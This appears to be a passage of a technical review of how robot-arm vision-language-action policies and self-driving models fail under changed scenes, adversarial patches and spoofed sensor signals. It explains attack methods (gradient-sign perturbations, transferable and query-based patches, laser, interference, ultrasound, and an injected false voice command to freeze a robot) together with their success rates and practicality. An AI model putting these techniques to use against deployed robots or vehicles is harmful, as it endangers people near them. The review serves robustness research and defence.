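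Some of the camera changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. The pose changes are smaller, with the joint angles differing from normal by a combined 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). But the arm still has to take a path that the demonstrations don't contain, and it appears in parts of the camera image where it rarely appeared during training. The cloned kart driver had a similar problem, because it had almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. Misleading joint readings probably don't explain the failures, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate fell to 37.2% with the pose changes, but Cui and colleagues found that it works normally with random joint readings.

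A wrist camera helps because the tests moved only the external camera, so the close-up view of the gripper still resembled the training images. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, its success rate under camera changes dropped from 59.7% to 16.8%.

They also attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-fast to varied training data, but the table gives this explanation little support. π0 had the second-lowest success of the six models under pose changes, and π0-fast, a variant that encodes its actions differently, beat it by 50 points under camera changes. The ten models are also less varied than their number suggests, since five are OpenVLA or models derived from it.

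### What the policies relied on

Fei and colleagues ran four further tests to find out which cues the models used. They first separated the layout changes into extra objects and moved targets. For five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, extra objects lowered success only slightly, so these models could pick out the target among distractors. But success dropped sharply when the target moved, as one would expect if a model had learned to reach for the usual spot.

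When every camera image was blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so the models weren't simply replaying a fixed motion. When only the external camera was blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. They could often succeed with the wrist camera alone, which helps explain why changes in lighting did so little harm to models that have one.

The other two tests concerned language. Rewording had done surprisingly little harm, although some of the new instructions were very odd, such as one that called a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". A model might cope with such changes by understanding the sentence, by picking out keywords, or by ignoring the instruction altogether. Fei and colleagues thought the models were unlikely to be relying on keywords, because success barely fell when some of the rewrites replaced them.

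When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on the Object tasks. They report a significant drop only on the Long tasks, which have several steps. They also kept the Object scenes but asked for a different item. Success fell almost to zero because the models usually carried out the original task. For example, a model told to put the butter in the basket put in the alphabet soup instead.

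These two results explain why policies appear to tolerate rewording. A reworded instruction still describes the scene's usual task, so a policy that ignores the instruction and does that task passes the test. The problem shows only when the instruction gives a different goal.

However, VLAs do not seem to ignore language on every kind of task. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object tasks but only 53.2% of Goal tasks, and seven of the ten models did worst on the Goal group. The Goal tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task to do, and a policy has to get some information from the instruction. This is hard to reconcile with the blank-instruction test, because removing the instruction should hurt the Goal group most.

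Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the robot's motion. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

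They interpret these results as memorisation. The random letters and the missing bottle are weaker evidence of this than the moved targets, because neither case has a correct action and the demonstrations never showed a robot declining to act. When a target is moved, the task remains possible. OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position on the study's distance scale, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. On Goal tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models never succeeded. The "0.0%" in the paper's abstract therefore describes the worst conditions. Success under new object appearances, backgrounds or wording varied a lot between models and task groups.

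### Two changes at once

A robot in a new kitchen will probably face new lighting, a new background and a different camera position together. To measure whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects imply, Fei and colleagues use a covariance. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of the four. If a tester runs equally many trials in each condition and keeps only the successes, s₁₁/S of them have both changes. The measure compares this share with the one expected if the two changes occurred independently among the successes:

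Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

A policy might always succeed with neither change, half the time with either one alone, and a quarter of the time with both. Then S = 2.25 and s₁₁/S = 1/9. Each change appears in 0.75/2.25 = 1/3 of the successes, so Δ = 1/9 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 0, which indicates no interaction. If the success rate with both changes were only 0.10, S would be 2.10 and Δ would be about 0.048 − 0.286² ≈ −0.034. The negative sign means the combination is harder than the separate effects imply.

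Multiplying out the formula simplifies it to Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S². So Δ is zero exactly when the relative robustness under both changes equals the product of the values under each change alone, as with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 above.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six changes, leaving out rewording, with 2,000 trials per condition. They report a consistently negative Δ, and a chi-square test rejected independence at the 5% level for 12 of the pairs. The evidence was strongest for a new background combined with a moved camera. Success was 85.75% with the new background alone and 57.30% with the moved camera alone. If the effects multiplied, and success with neither change was the model's usual 97.1%, success with both should be about 51%, but it was 37.70%. With a moved camera and a new starting pose, it was 19.05%.

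They attribute the interaction to entangled features inside the network. A simpler explanation is that each task allows a limited error. If a gripper can be off by 3 cm and still grasp a handle, a change that shifts its aim by 2 cm may do no harm, but two such changes together can make the grasp fail. Either way, a tester who measures one change at a time and multiplies the results will be too optimistic.

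### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on these tests. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) evaluated six publicly released policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* and ran each set of tests three times. Two are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will develop. On unchanged LIBERO tasks, all six averaged between 96.5% and 98.1%. On the LIBERO-Plus changes other than rewording, their averages ranged from 70.69% to 85.31%.

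π0.5 had the best average. It succeeded in 70.63% of trials with camera changes and 75.12% with pose changes. Fei and colleagues had measured 13.8% and 6.0% for π0 on the same benchmark tasks, which are slightly harder than those in the table above because they removed tasks that most models solved.

The six models were still weak against camera and pose changes, though. Their success averaged 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under pose changes, compared with 95.42% under changed lighting. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in only 38.40% of trials with changed poses. Scores on unchanged tasks did not predict these weaknesses. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on unchanged tasks but came fifth of six under the changes, and the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.37. With six models, that correlation is only descriptive, and Wang and colleagues consider just three of the six evaluations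 faithful enough to the official protocol for strict comparison. Those three still differed by 14.62 points under the changes, but by only 1.36 without them.

Wang and colleagues also used LIBERO-Para, a separate set of tasks with paraphrased instructions. Success ranged from 51.16% for FastWAM, a world-action model, to 82.24% for UnifoLM-VLA-0. On average, the six models scored 13 points lower on LIBERO-Para than on LIBERO-Plus's own reworded tasks. Their ranking also differed between the two tests, with Cosmos Policy second on one and fifth on the other. Losses this large show that the models' actions depend on the wording, but a high score is ambiguous because a policy can get one by either understanding the paraphrase or ignoring it. Replacing the goal, as Fei and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases.

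### Driving in new scenes, towns and weather

Many driving benchmarks share LIBERO's problem of testing policies on the kinds of situations they trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. On the routes with something new, the success rates of seven learned driving models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the matching routes. The success rate of SimLingo, a VLA for driving, dropped from 79.3% to 55.0%.

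Perception errors cannot explain all of these failures, because one of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, and its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. Its score on the standard roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, failed completely when they removed the sign. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to familiar roadworks equipment, but not to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

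A wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road, reduced the scores of the four strongest models from near 100 to 0. One of these models was TransFuser++, even though the picture does not affect its lidar. The models performed fairly well when an unfamiliar object only required them to slow down or stop as usual, with an average loss of 7.2%. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended this driver to handle these scenes, so its success mainly shows that the routes are passable.

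A change of town may reduce a policy's performance less than a change of scene. In *CORAL* (2026), a lidar-based policy trained by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town succeeded on 99.0% of routes there and on at least 93.0% in four unfamiliar towns. Its lowest success rate across all eight towns was 68.0%. The policy stayed within 0.35 m of the intended line on average in every town, so poor lane-following probably did not cause the failures. *TaCarla* (2026) tested other models in an unfamiliar town and found much lower driving scores, with 22.35 out of 100 for DiffusionDrive and 52.95 for an earlier version of PlanT. These scores combine the distance completed with penalties for infractions. However, a score from a new town alone does not separate the effect of the town from the difficulty of its routes.

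Darkness and rain reduce contrast in camera images, whereas fog absorbs and scatters lidar pulses. For their road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues approximated the effect on lidar by keeping each point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where a larger α means worse weather. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points at 10 m would remain, but only 37% of those at 50 m. They also added false points close to the car to imitate reflections from droplets.

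Night seems particularly hard for cameras. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), rain and snow each reduced the accuracy of the object detector YOLO11m by about 24%, and night reduced it roughly twice as much. The study measured detection alone, with no car acting on the results.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night. The 100 routes contained roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed objects on 6 of 34 routes by day and 16 of 33 on the stormy night. LEAD, which also has lidar and radar, hit them on 9 of 34 routes by day and 7 of 33 on the stormy night.

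Sahu and colleagues conclude that lidar and radar may be necessary in bad weather. The result is consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because the two models differ in much more than their sensors. Judging by the counts, each route also appears to have been run in only one kind of weather, so the night routes themselves may have been harder for SimLingo. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when a carmaker fits an already trained policy to a vehicle with its sensors in different places. Testing that would require moving one policy's sensors and keeping everything else fixed.

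The models were not safe even in good weather. All three of LEAD's routes with red-light violations were in clear daylight, though three is too few to show that daylight was the cause. LEAD's overall success rate was 37.00%, compared with 82.10% on Bench2Drive, an established CARLA benchmark, even though the towns were in the training set.

### Why recorded drives miss these failures

An open-loop test feeds a policy recorded sensor data and compares its output with what the human driver did. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they average together errors that have different consequences. For example, two policies have the same average absolute error if both are wrong by one degree of wheel angle in every frame, even if one alternates between left and right and the other always errs to the left. On the road, the first car would wobble slightly. The second, at 30 km/h and with 2.7 m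 between its axles, would drift about two metres sideways in three seconds unless it corrected itself.

A recording cannot show whether a policy would recover after drifting two metres to the left, because it contains no view from that position. This limitation matters more in a new town or on a dark road, where small errors are more likely and the training data may include even fewer examples of recovery. Tests on recordings can also overstate the effect of a disturbance. In the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, some disturbances greatly increased the error on recordings but had little visible effect on the driving.

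Some newer simulators combine real scenes with closed-loop driving by reconstructing a street from recorded sensor data and rendering what the cameras would see from wherever the policy has steered the car. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance model openpilot, uses three such simulators alongside NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. In its tests on AlpaSim, one of the three simulators, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the policy stops where the original driver kept going, a car behind will not brake, so the simulator may register a crash that a real driver would have avoided.

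## Adversarial images and objects in the camera's view

An attacker can search for a policy's particular weaknesses and choose a disturbance that exploits them, whereas fog or a bumped camera exposes them only by chance. An attacker who has the network's parameters can search quickly by calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the robot's action.

### Finding the most harmful small change

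Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the observation o but may not alter any input by more than a budget ε. A loss L measures how bad the resulting action is, and the attacker tries to

maximise L(π(o + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the distance between π(o + δ) and a chosen action, such as standing still.

The simplest method takes a single step. The gradient of L gives the rate at which L changes as each input rises. The attacker adds ε to every input with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one:

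δ = ε · sign(∇ₒL)

For example, a steering policy might receive two brightness values between 0 and 1 and output an angle in degrees, a = 4o₁ − 6o₂, where positive means right. With o = (0.5, 0.3), the angle is 0.2 degrees. The attacker wants the car to go right, so L is the angle and its gradient is (4, −6). With a budget of 0.02, the attacker raises the first input to 0.52 and lowers the second to 0.28. The angle doubles to 4 × 0.52 − 6 × 0.28 = 0.4 degrees.

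The effect grows with the number of inputs. The kart driver described earlier was also linear, and took 25 × 19 × 3 = 1,425 colour values as inputs. If all its weights had the same magnitude w, the gradient-sign step would move the joystick by 1,425εw, because every input would push the same way. Random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel out, and would typically move it by only √1,425 εw, or about 38εw. The attacker's change therefore has about 38 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a policy that passes a noise test may still be easy to attack. Deep networks are not linear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

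In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues used the single-step method to attack policies that play Atari games. Small changes to the screen image sharply reduced the scores, even when the attacker had computed the changes on a different policy trained for the same game.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the problem over a whole run in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their state-adversarial decision process, the attacker replaces the true state s that the policy would observe with a false state ν(s), chosen from a permitted set of states close to s. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state and the reward depend on s and the action. For example, if an attacker makes the lane appear 20 cm to the left, the attack changes how the policy steers but does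 not itself move the car.

The attacker tries to minimize the policy's total reward, which may not mean causing the largest error at each step. For example, small steering errors that all point left can do more harm than larger ones that alternate between left and right. For a fixed policy, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's action is the false observation given to the policy.

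### From changed pixels to printed patches

To change every pixel, an attacker has to get into the camera feed. An adversarial patch only has to be somewhere the camera can see it. It may use any colours, but it can cover only a small part of the image, often around 5%. Its appearance also changes as the camera or the light moves. Attackers therefore optimise the patch p for its average effect:

maximise the average of L(π(x ⊕ T(p))) over images x and transformations T

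Here T moves, rotates, tilts or brightens the patch, and ⊕ pastes it into the image. A pattern that works from only one angle scores poorly on average across these changes, so the optimisation moves away from it.

The patch must also keep misleading the robot over many control steps, because a robot misled for only a few can often recover. LIBERO allows 220 to 520 control steps per episode, depending on the task group.

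### Patches computed from the policy itself

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025) introduced early adversarial patches against VLAs. These patches require white-box access and directly target the policy's output. One type pushes the robot's action as far as possible from the correct one, and another pulls it towards an action the attacker has chosen. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in simulation, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of episodes without a patch, 71.7% with a patch of random noise, and 0% with the strongest of these optimised patches.

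That attack assumes the attacker can optimise over the robot's entire run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) limit the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames. The attacker can still use the model's internal information, including attention maps, which show how strongly the model links each word of the instruction to each part of the image. The method puts the patch where attention is strongest, then optimises its pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply.

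Wang and colleagues' patch, made using 30 frames, caused OpenVLA to fail in 81.0% of simulated episodes, averaged over four task groups with 1,000 episodes each. The older patch that maximises action error caused failure in about 59% when limited to the same 30 frames. In the runs that Wang and colleagues illustrate, another older patch pushed the arm off course only briefly, and the arm usually recovered, whereas their own patch kept diverting it.

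These percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies. Wang and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of episodes that fail, which would include episodes that would have failed anyway. But on the Long tasks, they report a rate of only 12.0% for one older patch made from 10 frames, although OpenVLA normally fails about 46% of those tasks without a patch. By that definition, the patch greatly reduced failures. Perhaps Wang and colleagues counted only episodes that the model would otherwise have completed, or used a version of OpenVLA that fails less often.

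### Patches for policies the attacker cannot inspect

Attackers who don't have the victim model's parameters can compute a patch on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the victim. Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA as the surrogate. They optimized their patch mainly to shift the image features (the numbers the network computes from the image before it outputs an action) as far as possible from their normal values.

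They expect this to transfer because different VLAs represent images in related ways. Suppose the victim's features equal the surrogate's features multiplied by a matrix A, plus a remainder. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, it shifts the victim's by at least

σ_min(A) · |Δz| − ε_E

where σ_min(A) is the factor by which A stretches the direction it shrinks most, and ε_E limits how much the remainder can change. A linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and the best-matched directions agreed almost perfectly. But σ_min depends on the worst-matched direction and could be close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. A large shift in features also need not produce a harmful action. The argument makes transfer plausible, and only experiments can show how much occurs.

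In simulation, the patch cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO groups from 98.25% to 5.75%. It cut the success rate of π0, which has a different design and training data, only from 92.0% to 86.0%. Each figure comes from 400 episodes. When Lu and colleagues made the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with real-robot data and tested it in the same simulator, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 40.25% of episodes. How well the patch transfers therefore depends on the training data as well as the design of the model used to make it.

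An attacker can also query the policy under attack directly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can submit images and instructions and see the resulting actions. The attacker tries many variations of a patch and adjusts it towards those that produce actions closest to the target, such as making the arm freeze. To keep the patch looking natural, the method starts from an ordinary picture and searches through images that a diffusion model can generate.

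OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of simulated episodes without a patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture used as the patch, and 86.0% with the optimised patch. The ordinary picture shows how much a new object alone raises the failure rate. These rates count any failed task, so they do not measure how often the robot performed the action the attacker wanted.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed an adversarial patch under the object that the robot had to handle. They computed two versions of the patch on FastWAM, each using a different measure of change inside the network, and tested them on four other policies. The simulator rendered the patch as a flat 25 cm square, so objects could cover parts of it and it appeared in perspective in each camera's view.

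The table gives success rates in simulation for these attacks. The figures for Liu and colleagues are for the first of their two versions, and those for Han and colleagues are converted from failure rates.

| Study | Attacker's access | Policy attacked | Episodes per condition | No patch | Random or ordinary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 patches, listed by Lu and colleagues | Victim's parameters | OpenVLA | – | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
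| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA's parameters | OpenVLA-OFT | 400 | 98.25% | – | 5.75% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA's parameters | π0 | 400 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% |
| Han and colleagues | Victim's actions | OpenVLA | – | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| Han and colleagues | Victim's actions | π0-fast | – | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM's parameters | OpenVLA-OFT | 400 | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
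| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM's parameters | π0 | 400 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% |

Much of the gap between the two results for π0 comes from the test conditions. When Liu and colleagues recomputed Lu and colleagues' kind of patch on FastWAM and put it under the objects at the same size as their own patch, π0 succeeded in only 49.0% of episodes. Even a patch of random colours in that position lowered π0's success by about 17 percentage points.

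When Liu and colleagues moved their patch to three other places on the table, π0's success rate rose from 24.25% to between 50.00% and 77.00%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 49.25% to between 75.25% and 86.25%. The top of OpenVLA-OFT's range is about the same as its success rate with a random patch under the object.

The patch's position can also determine which part of a task fails. Six of the Long tasks require the robot to move two objects. Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object and ran 300 episodes across the five policies with each of their two versions. The robots completed only 10 episodes with one version and 7 with the other, but in 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively, they had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could use this to spoil one step of a task and leave the earlier steps intact.

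### Trials on real arms

The strongest physical evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who mounted a printed 18 cm square on a stand facing the overhead camera of an industrial arm running OpenVLA. They ran 50 trials per task and condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

The comparison runs left the stand's position empty, so part of the drop could come from having any large, colourful board in view. In the simulations above, ordinary or random patches reduced OpenVLA's performance by about 5 to 16 percentage points. The drops on the real arm were much larger, at 60 and 50 points, so the optimised pattern probably caused most of the decline.

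The other physical tests are smaller or less quantitative. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks three times with a patch, and the robot failed every time. If that means nine trials, a true success rate as high as 28% would be consistent with the result at the 95% level. Han and colleagues showed a Franka arm stopping when they put a patch in view, resuming when they removed it, and stopping again when they put it back. The repeated switching is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but one task with a bread slice and a basket is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Liu and colleagues report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot.

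### Access, time and placement

White-box access is realistic for someone attacking a robot that runs a published model, because anyone can download OpenVLA or π0. A company that fine-tunes such a model and keeps the result secret is less protected than it might expect. A patch computed on OpenVLA nearly disabled its fine-tuned version, OpenVLA-OFT. However, both models in that test were trained on LIBERO's simulated scenes. An attacker usually won't have recordings from the target robot's kitchen or factory, so the weaker result for the surrogate trained on real-robot data is probably closer to what they would achieve.

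An attacker who can only query the model needs many queries. By default, Han and colleagues use 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. At a tenth of a second per query, that would take almost six hours. This is practical for an attacker who owns the same robot or can run the model on a server. An attacker who had to show each image to the victim's robot would need hours of undisturbed access, and the owner would probably notice. Using fewer queries also makes the attack less effective. In one test, 12,800 queries made 49% of episodes fail, while the full 204,800 made all of them fail.

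The attacker is assumed to see only the start of a run, which leaves too little time to make a patch before that run ends. At LIBERO's usual 20 steps per second, 30 frames last 1.5 seconds and the longest permitted episode lasts 26. Wang and colleagues needed 47 to 53 seconds to compute a patch on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, so the episode would be over before the attacker could print anything. The attack makes more sense against a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker could place the patch before a later run. But that attacker may be able to watch a whole run, and would then have no reason to use only the first 30 frames.

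All of these attacks are limited by the need to place something in the camera's view. To put a 25 cm square under the right object, an attacker has to reach the workspace and know which object the robot will handle. Someone with that much access could also remove the object or cover the camera. A patch is more useful to an attacker who wants the failure to look accidental, affect only one task, or happen after they have left. Natural-looking patterns help because staff may be less likely to remove a picture from the table than a square of coloured static.

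An attacker who cannot enter the workspace could plausibly send the patch in, for example on a parcel that a sorting robot will pick up, but would have little control over the angle, distance and lighting. Liu and colleagues fixed the position of the patch in each task, and their results for other places on the table suggest that a badly placed patch would often have little more effect than a random patch.

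### Patches and hidden noise for cars

Attackers can reach a road more easily than a robot's workspace. Sato, Shen and colleagues (*Dirty Road Can Attack*, 2021) designed a patch that looks like dirt on the road and misleads lane-centring software, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They tested it on openpilot, mainly in simulation and on recorded drives.

A road patch is harder to optimise than one for a fixed camera because the car's movement changes the view. Once the patch turns the car slightly to the left, the next image shows the patch from farther left. The method therefore simulates how the car moves after each steering error and adjusts the recorded images to match. This is a physical case of the state-adversarial process, in which the attacker plans a series of errors that together take the car out of its lane.

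Recent attacks on end-to-end driving have also altered the image after the camera captures it. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) encode a camera frame in the compressed form used by an image generator, make small changes to this encoding, and generate a new frame that looks almost the same. The changes are meant to disturb the features that the driving model extracts, especially those for the road ahead.

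Zeng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's planned path would lead to a collision, leave the road or stray too far from the lane. The method succeeded on 87.14% of daytime and 85.98% of night-time samples for SimLingo. For TransFuser, an earlier version of TransFuser++, it succeeded on 88.24% of samples from ordinary highway driving. Another method reached 97.06% on the same samples but visibly damaged the images.

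These rates come from open-loop tests on single frames, which can overstate the effect on actual driving because a car can correct a bad plan when the next frame arrives. To prevent that correction, the attacker has to alter many frames in a row. Zeng and colleagues also report that the attack substantially degraded driving in closed-loop tests in CARLA.

The attack is far from practical on a moving car. Each frame takes about 6.7 seconds to generate, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres and makes dozens of new decisions. The attacker also has to replace the camera images inside the vehicle. Someone with that access could send the driving model a completely different picture, and passengers normally don't look at the camera feed, so making the change invisible offers little benefit except against automated checks or a later review of the logs. (Attackers who cannot get inside can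 instead aim light or other signals at the sensors.)

According to the study's abstract, an attacker needs to know only that the car uses a transformer, a common type of neural network. But the study's threat model also gives the attacker gradients from the car's own vision network, which is white-box access to that part of the system. Only the tests in which images made for one model mislead another support the abstract's claim. Even then, the attacker would have to get the altered images into the car.

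### Walking controllers

The same kind of attack works on policies that don't use a camera. Many walking robots rely on proprioception, readings of the body's tilt, and a commanded speed and direction. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024) attacked learned controllers for four-legged robots with sequences of small disturbances, including false sensor readings, changing commands and pushes on the body. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose the disturbances. The attacks made robots fall, both in simulation and in a test on a real robot, even though the controllers had withstood ordinary robustness tests.

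The order and timing of disturbances matter because a robot in mid-stride can absorb a push at one moment and fall from the same push a fraction of a second later. Random pushes rarely come in a sequence that exploits this, but a trained attacker can learn when the robot is least stable.

Few attackers could carry out such an attack. Changing the joint readings requires access to the robot's internal electronics or software, and well-timed pushes require someone or something beside the robot that can react within a stride. Changing the commands is easier for an attacker who controls the joystick or radio link, but that attacker could more easily make the robot fall by steering it down stairs. The method is more useful to the robot's developers, because every fall it finds results from a sequence of small disturbances that the controller should have survived, and some of those sequences could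 also occur by accident on rough ground.

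## False signals sent to cameras, lidar, GPS and motion sensors

A printed patch has to be somewhere in the camera's view, where someone may notice it. An attacker can instead aim a signal at the sensor from a distance and switch it off afterwards. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as real, while jamming only drowns out the true signal. Both work because a sensor converts light, radio waves or vibration into a voltage, and the voltage carries no record of where the signal came from. (An attacker who has already reached a vehicle's internal network can skip the sensors and send false messages directly.)

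### Light, interference and sound at the camera

A camera measures how much light falls on each pixel during an exposure. A laser pointed into the lens can push the pixels to their maximum value, leaving no information about the scene in the image. A low sun can have the same effect. A projector can cast a false picture onto the scene or into the lens, and the camera records it along with the real scene.

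Many cameras read their pixels row by row, so each row captures a slightly different moment. A rapidly flickering laser lights some rows and misses others, which leaves coloured stripes across the image.

Electromagnetic interference affects the image after capture, on the connection that carries it from the sensor chip to the processor. The processor discards rows that arrive with errors. Each pixel records only one colour and the processor fills in the others from a fixed pattern, so a missing row can give the following rows the wrong colours. Interference can also corrupt memory addresses, which makes the processor join parts of different frames.

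Sound can disturb a camera through its image stabiliser, which uses motion sensors such as gyroscopes. A small gyroscope typically measures rotation from the movement of a vibrating mass, and ultrasound at the right frequency can shake that mass. The gyroscope then registers a rotation that never happened, and the stabiliser compensates for it, which blurs the image. A drone or walking robot that balances with such a gyroscope could similarly correct for a tilt it doesn't have.

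### Signal attacks on robot arms

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how false sensor signals affect VLAs. (A different team made the transferable patches described earlier.) In their "Real-Sim-Real" procedure, they recorded the patterns that real attack signals produce in cameras and microphones, or copied the effects from published attacks, and added them to simulated LIBERO tasks. They then used the settings from the simulation to attack a real Franka arm. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the policy or the type of sensor.

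Six of the attacks target cameras, and two target the microphone that picks up the robot's instructions. One microphone attack drowns out the instruction, and the other adds an inaudible command telling the robot to ignore it and stay still.

The table gives the success rate in simulation, averaged over the four LIBERO groups, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm. The simulated camera attacks are at their strongest setting.

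| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5%, 5/10 | 97.1%, 8/10 | 94.2%, 10/10 | 85.5%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0.0%, 0/10 | 47.6%, 0/10 | 52.8%, 0/10 | 61.3%, 0/10 |
| Projected picture | 39.3%, 0/10 | 93.3%, 1/10 | 91.2%, 1/10 | 84.2%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 5.9%, 0/10 | 83.0%, 0/10 | 76.1%, 3/10 | 77.5%, 0/10 |
| Interference: stripes | 46.3%, 0/10 | 96.1%, 0/10 | 93.2%, 6/10 | 84.1%, 0/10 |
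| Interference: joined frames | 2.2%, 0/10 | 66.4%, 0/10 | 76.2%, 0/10 | 76.3%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.0%, 0/10 | 44.6%, 0/10 | 61.4%, 1/10 | 67.9%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0.1%, 0/10 | 62.5%, 7/10 | 18.5%, 0/10 | 37.6%, 3/10 |
| False command added | 46.8%, 3/10 | 1.8%, 0/10 | 78.3%, 9/10 | 85.5%, 9/10 |

In simulation, OpenVLA was by far the most vulnerable to the camera attacks. Lu and colleagues say the other three models were more resilient partly because they used several cameras. But on the real arm, which had two cameras, those three models completed 28 of 30 trials without an attack and 12 of 180 under the camera attacks.

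The camera attacks make it hard to accept Lu and colleagues' description of the real and simulated results as strongly aligned. A projected picture lowered π0's success rate by only 3 percentage points in simulation, but on the real arm it cut successes from ten out of ten to one. One possible reason is that the simulated strength is a weight for blending a pattern into the image, which doesn't correspond to any particular laser or projector. The real policies may also have been more fragile because they had trained on only an hour of demonstrations of one block-moving task. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since zero successes are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, but the real losses were still clearly larger than the simulated ones.

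In the microphone tests, OpenVLA-OFT without a usable instruction still succeeded in 97.6% of Object tasks but in only 10.2% of Goal tasks, which all share one scene. The blank-instruction test by Fei and colleagues did not show this pattern. A false command stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely but did not affect π0-fast. OpenVLA-OFT has a component that strengthens the instruction's influence on image processing, and Lu and colleagues think this made it more likely to obey the false command. As with reworded instructions, resistance to a false command may only mean that a policy makes little use of language.

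The defence tested was to train the models further on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera attacks. Under medium ultrasound blur, this raised OpenVLA's average success from almost zero to 44.4% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68.4% to 96.5%. Success without an attack fell by less than 3 percentage points for three of the models and rose very slightly for π0-fast. OpenVLA's success improved less against joined frames, from 4.2% to 15.6%, and hardly at all against projected pictures, from 42.5% to 45.2%.

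All of these results come from simulation, with the same six types of attack in training and testing. The simulated attacks were much milder than the real ones, so the results provide little evidence about whether the defence would protect a real arm.

### Blurred cameras on a simulated car

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested the ultrasound attack in closed-loop driving. The attack blurred the camera images of two end-to-end driving agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both agents also use lidar data, which the attack did not alter.

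The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

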